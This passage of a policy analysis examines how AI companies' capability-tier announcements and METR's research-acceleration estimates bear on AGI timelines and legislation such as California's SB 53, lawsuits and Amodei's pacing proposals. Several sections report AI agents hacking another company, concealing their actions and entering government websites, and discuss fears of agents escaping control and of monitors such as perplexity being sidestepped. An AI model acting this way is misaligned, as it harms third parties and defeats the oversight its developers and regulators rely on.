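Tests of less clearly defined work support METR's decision to limit its claim to well-specified tasks. Leading models fell short on tasks from Epoch AI's staff and when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations. AI research includes much work of this kind, such as deciding which experiment to run or whether a surprising result is real. A company could double its pace of progress on benchmarks while its models improve much more slowly at such work.

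### From a faster pace to an earlier date

A forecaster turns an acceleration into a date by dividing the time remaining at the old pace by the speedup. The table shows this calculation for a milestone that would take six years at the pace of March 2024 to October 2025.

| Estimate | Pace compared with before | Years until the milestone |
|---|---|---|
| No acceleration | 1 | 6 |
| Lowest of METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 | 5.5 |
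| All developers | 1.4 | 4.3 |
| Anthropic, low end of the 95% interval | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| Anthropic, central estimate | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| Anthropic, high end of the 95% interval | 2.8 | 2.1 |

Choosing between Anthropic's own figure (1.9) and the one for all developers (1.4) therefore moves the date by about 13 months. Someone who wants to know when the first company will reach AGI might use 1.9, if they think Anthropic will be that company. The figure of 1.4 is safer for predicting what several companies will be able to do.

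The calculation works only if the six years were estimated at the old pace. Many forecasters had already allowed for some help from AI in their dates, so dividing their remaining time by 1.9 would count part of the acceleration twice. Ryan Greenblatt, for instance, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to Mowshowitz. If his forecast already assumed 1.3, a new estimate of 1.9 would shorten the remaining time by about a third rather than almost half. Mowshowitz made only minor changes because he had already expected something like METR's result.

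The milestone's timing also depends on whether the new pace lasts. The milestone would arrive after 5.1 years if the pace held for one year and then fell back to normal, or after about two years if the pace rose by half every year. Cotra thinks compounding is a reasonable default, and that the simplest extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. Mowshowitz quotes a less extreme extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and almost fully automates it by the end of that year.

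METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, which favours the faster scenarios. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers cannot judge how far into the future that finding holds.

The remaining assumption is that everything still missing will improve as fast as the benchmark scores. Suppose four of the forecaster's six years are for well-specified tasks and two are for skills that still improve at the old pace, such as judgment about open-ended work. If developers have to solve these problems one after the other, AGI takes 4.1 years, instead of the 3.2 it would take if everything improved 1.9 times as fast. If they can work on both at once, AGI takes 2.1 years, the time needed for the well-specified tasks. But working on both at once would have taken only four years at the old pace, so the forecaster's original estimate of six would have been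 too long.

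## How tier announcements are used in lawmaking and governance

Lawmakers can act on a tier announcement without using it to predict when AGI will arrive. If a model might help an amateur make a weapon, a government may have good reason to require safeguards, however far away AGI is. But people who want new laws often make broader claims, such as that AI is advancing faster than legislation or that AGI is close. A model reaching a weapons or hacking tier is good evidence of a possible hazard, but much weaker evidence for these broader claims.

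### California's case for regulation

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, in September 2024. He said the state needed safety rules but wanted them "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI. He then asked a group of academics for advice. They published their final report on 17 June 2025, less than four weeks after Anthropic activated ASL-3.

In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) used the companies' tiers to show what had changed since the veto. They cited OpenAI's Medium ratings (a tier below High that the company still used in February 2025), Anthropic's warning that its next model might need ASL-3 safeguards, its later activation of them, and Google's early warning about hacking by Gemini 2.5 Pro. In their view, the companies' reporting "reveals concerning capability jumps across threat categories".

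They claimed that specific hazards were growing, mainly novices getting help with weapons and people losing control of AI systems. They discussed AGI separately, calling it an "uncertain variable" and noting that experts disagree about how to define it, when it might arrive and whether anyone can build it. They did not use the tiers to argue that AGI was near.

The announcements offered weaker evidence than the phrase "capability jumps" suggests, since none of them established that a model could help a novice make a weapon. The report also misstates the ASL-3 decision when it says that Anthropic "could not rule out that these safeguards were not needed", which is the reverse of what the company meant.

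Bommasani and colleagues took no position on any bill. They proposed principles such as more disclosure, outside assessment, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting harmful incidents. These measures would help a government find out how dangerous the models are. A possible hazard is enough to justify them, though it might not be enough to justify a ban.

### From company policy to SB 53

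California's legislature took up the recommendations in a narrower bill, SB 53. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a July hearing, opened by warning that a frontier model could "help cure disease or design the next pandemic". The committee proposed requiring developers to include capability thresholds in their safety plans and disclose when a model exceeded one, which would have made tier announcements a legal duty.

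By September, legislators had softened the bill in response to opposition. The committee's second analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), describes a version that requires summaries of each new model's risk assessments and their results. Large developers must also publish a safety framework, comply with it, and describe the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities. The thresholds "may include" several tiers, but the bill does not define them.

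The bill defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon, evades its developer's or user's control, or carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A court could apply this definition without deciding whether the model was AGI.

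Anthropic supported the bill, while two business groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it. California enacted it later that month. According to Williams and Freund, the companies' frameworks also served as a foundation for the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI, and for the European Union's AI Act. Legislators therefore drew more on the tiers as a ready-made procedure to write into law than on any single announcement.

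### Senators and state prosecutors

In September 2026, a week after OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra Critical and its president welcomed the "AGI era", senators were questioning the company about a breach. In *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman* (2026), Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, responded to press reports about the agents that had broken into another company's systems and concealed what they were doing. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) connected the senators' questions to fears that AI programs could escape human control.

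Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, came closer to asking about a designation. TMTPost's *美国参议员致信OpenAI*, a Chinese news report on his letter of 10 September, reports that he asked OpenAI which risk standards had allowed it to release Astra and whether government agencies had helped assess it. He was worried that Astra could carry out cyberattacks and that its reasoning was harder to monitor than that of earlier models. He wanted OpenAI to stop offering its models to the public if it could not show that it could monitor them well enough.

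His question about standards applies directly to the Critical tier, because OpenAI's framework sets out the safeguards a model in that tier needs before release. But he was concerned with what one product could do and whether its maker could supervise it, and he would have had the same reason to ask even if everyone agreed that AGI was decades away.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, also relied on incidents. Sutton (2026) reports in *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* that Uthmeier cited harm to minors and cases in which OpenAI's systems had hacked outside servers and entered government websites, sometimes without the company's knowledge. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) adds that Florida asked the judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI later said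 it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards in place.

Incidents are easier to use in court than tier announcements because incidents have dates, victims and records. A tier announcement usually describes what a model might do, but it could still help a prosecutor show that a company knew about a danger before an incident.

### Amodei's proposals for slowing AI

In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that legislation was too slow for a technology "advancing at a lightning pace". In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he pointed to general progress, such as models going in four years from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted mandatory tests for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated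 research, which are much the same domains as in the companies' frameworks. He also cited Claude Mythos, although Anthropic had never given it a hacking tier.

By September, Amodei also wanted the companies to slow down, and he gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

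Neither reason was a tier announcement. Amodei was arguing from the acceleration itself, two months before Anthropic declared its AI research threshold met.

He also said he had not supported a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so researchers could have learned little from the extra time. Current models can do both, and he thought studying them for an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This argument depends on AI's general capabilities, so a weapons tier would add little support for it.

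In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely but questioned whether the industry should regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares.

Amodei published a second essay on 30 November that proposes five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a slower pace at the frontier. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* that Amodei wants companies to assess the risks each time they start developing a model or deploy one internally. He also wants the government to block models that "reach certain capability thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety and security".

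Amodei's proposal would give tiers much more legal force than SB 53 does. The California law requires a company to have thresholds and follow its own plan. Under Amodei's proposal, a company whose safeguards had not kept up could not continue with the model.

### The speed limit and the release pause

The speed limit is a waiting period before a company can use a new model for AI research. Anthropic voluntarily adopted a short version. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research aimed at making future AI more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

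Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the 14-day offer inadequate. As an illustration, he supposed that six more generations of Claude would follow once recursive self-improvement took off. Waiting 14 days for each would add at most 84 days, while the proposed legal limit would add 360 to 540. Both delays would probably be shorter in practice, because researchers could keep working with the previous model while they waited.

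The waiting period starts when a model advances the frontier, regardless of its tier or whether Anthropic thinks the pace of research has doubled. This makes it harder for the company to avoid the wait by rewriting its AI research threshold, though it still decides which models count as advances.

Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company wanted to make sure safety and security measures keep up with development. Anthropic separately delayed the first stage of training its next frontier model by at least six weeks and planned to move more than 100 engineers to safety work.

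The November determination may have contributed to these decisions, since it concerned the same acceleration. But Amodei presented Anthropic's voluntary measures as first steps toward the law he was proposing. The policy requires less than these measures when Anthropic meets its AI research threshold. According to Williams and Freund, the February version then commits Anthropic to pursue the relevant safety roadmap goals, which the company does not treat as hard commitments.

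### OpenAI's proposed limits

OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman responded within hours, writing that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and that a company should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. Deutscher reports that they singled out perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as an important monitoring tool.

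The new limits would resemble the Preparedness Framework, except that they would concern general intelligence, while each existing tier concerns one kind of hazard. Altman and Brockman were therefore making a claim about how AI compares with people, which Astra's hacking designation alone could not establish.

A general limit on model intelligence could cover dangers that nobody has thought to test for, but it would be harder to set because regulators would need to know what level of intelligence makes each harm likely. They could track perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, but a company could remove most of a model's knowledge of virology and barely change its perplexity on ordinary text.

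### The November lawsuit

On 12 November, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), they want the court to stop the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems, and to stop AI systems from directing research into such systems.

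Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) combines past incidents, future hazards and the approach of AGI in one argument. It begins with the Hugging Face breach and other unauthorised actions by AI agents, then quotes the defendants' leaders on the chance of disaster and cites a Google DeepMind paper for the claim that AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030.

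They could also have cited a tier announcement from two days earlier, when Anthropic disclosed in its amended share prospectus that it met its AI research threshold. The complaint's eighth paragraph instead quotes the prospectus's warning that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Lawyers may find such a warning more useful than a threshold because a judge can understand it without knowing how Anthropic measures progress.

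Bot Mutiny lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful: recursive self-improvement, developing AGI or superintelligence, and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, that hack third parties or that can escape their developers' control. A judge could consider hacking based on past events. To rule on AGI, the court would need a definition of it and probably some view of how close the companies are to building it. By mid-November no court had ruled on the claims.

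### Tiers as a case against new laws

Designations can also support the case against regulation. In May 2025, Anthropic strengthened its safeguards before it had shown that Claude Opus 4 needed them, and no law required it to. An opponent of regulation could cite this as evidence that voluntary policies work. Bommasani and colleagues gave the companies some credit for publishing thresholds that trigger safety measures, but wrote that only time would show whether the companies were accountable enough to prevent the worst outcomes.

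In line with this argument, President Trump has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, though he is open to more guardrails, Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. Swenson connects Trump's support for rapid development to competition with China, not to the companies' record on tiers. Trump's adviser David Sacks went further and treated Anthropic's warnings as part of an attempt at regulatory capture, which would make them a reason to resist the rules the company wanted.

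The activation of ASL-3 is limited evidence that self-regulation works, because it shows only that one company followed its policy when doing so did not delay a launch. Anthropic has since dropped its promise to pause, partly because competitors might not pause too. Williams and Freund think that if competition is the problem, Anthropic's own reasoning implies that stronger regulation is needed. They also object that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

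Voluntary policies made regulation easier. California legislators could require companies to publish frameworks because several companies had shown it was possible. A good record under voluntary rules can therefore be an argument for making the rules compulsory, especially for competitors that never adopted them.

### Why a hazard law should not depend on AGI

A legislator might argue for protecting model weights because a stolen model could help terrorists make a known pathogen. That argument depends on what the model can do, who might steal it and how much harm they could cause, so it would be no weaker if AGI took until 2045. But if the legislator promoted the law as preparation for AGI by 2028, opponents could point to the missed date in 2029 and ask for repeal, even though the model would be just as dangerous.

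A law whose duties begin only with AGI can also come too late. OpenAI judged Astra's hacking ability to be Critical but would not formally declare the model AGI, so it could have argued that such a law did not cover Astra. A law covering models that can attack well-protected systems would avoid that dispute, though regulators would still have to decide which systems counted as well protected.

Rules on recursive self-improvement are different because the speed of AI research is part of the hazard. Weapons tiers cannot justify these rules, but METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled might. Legislators still don't need to predict a date for AGI. They could write a rule that applies only while an independent evaluator finds that automation is speeding up research by more than a stated amount.

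### What announcements reveal under a mandatory framework

When reporting is voluntary, outsiders learn little from a company's silence, since the company may have run no tests or kept the results private. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results with each new frontier model. If the developer reports no threshold crossing, a forecaster has somewhat better reason to believe that the developer looked for one and did not find it.

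Suppose 50 of 100 new models have reached a threshold. In the illustration below, mandatory reporting makes companies label nearly all 50. It also makes them label more of the models that fall short, because they worry about penalties for understating a risk.

| | Voluntary reporting | Mandatory reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Models that reached the threshold and got the label | 30 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
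| Models that fell short but got the label | 10 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Chance that a labelled model reached the threshold | 75% | 71% |
| Chance that an unlabelled model reached it | 33% | 6% |

In this example, a label becomes slightly weaker evidence of the capability, while the lack of a label becomes much stronger evidence that a model falls short. The actual effect depends on how companies respond. SB 53 lets them write their own thresholds and change them, as long as they publish any material change and a justification within 30 days. A company could respond by setting a higher threshold, which would change what readers can infer from a label or the lack of one.

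The penalties are also small. Legislators cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, which is 0.2% of the $500 million in annual revenue that makes a company a "large" developer. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that were reasonable at the time and made in good faith. A company that wrongly but reasonably concludes that its model is below a threshold would probably not break this rule.

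Some of the most useful information for forecasters remains private. Companies send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months, and the state exempts these summaries from public records requests. Officials may therefore learn about a dangerous internal model well before the public does. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also doesn't cover AI speeding up AI research, so a company could presumably comply without having a tier for that capability, even though such tiers bear most directly on AGI.

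Forecasters will also have to check which document an announcement was made under. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal obligations, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. A change to the policy may therefore leave those obligations unchanged, and the law may not have required a tier announced under the policy.

Liability could affect the wording of announcements too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes and endorses Amodei's statement that complying with AI legislation "should not protect AI companies from liability". A plaintiff could use a designation to show that a company knew about a danger, and the company could use it to show that it took care. Lawyers on both sides would closely read phrases such as "cannot rule out", which might make companies quicker to add safeguards but less willing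 to state plainly what a model can do.

Amodei proposes that governments block models that pass a threshold without better safeguards. If adopted, this rule would give companies a stronger reason to find that their models were below the threshold, as Anthropic did under its old policy. His proposal for embedded evaluators would then matter more, because evaluators with no product to release would see the same evidence as the company's staff and could dispute the company's finding.
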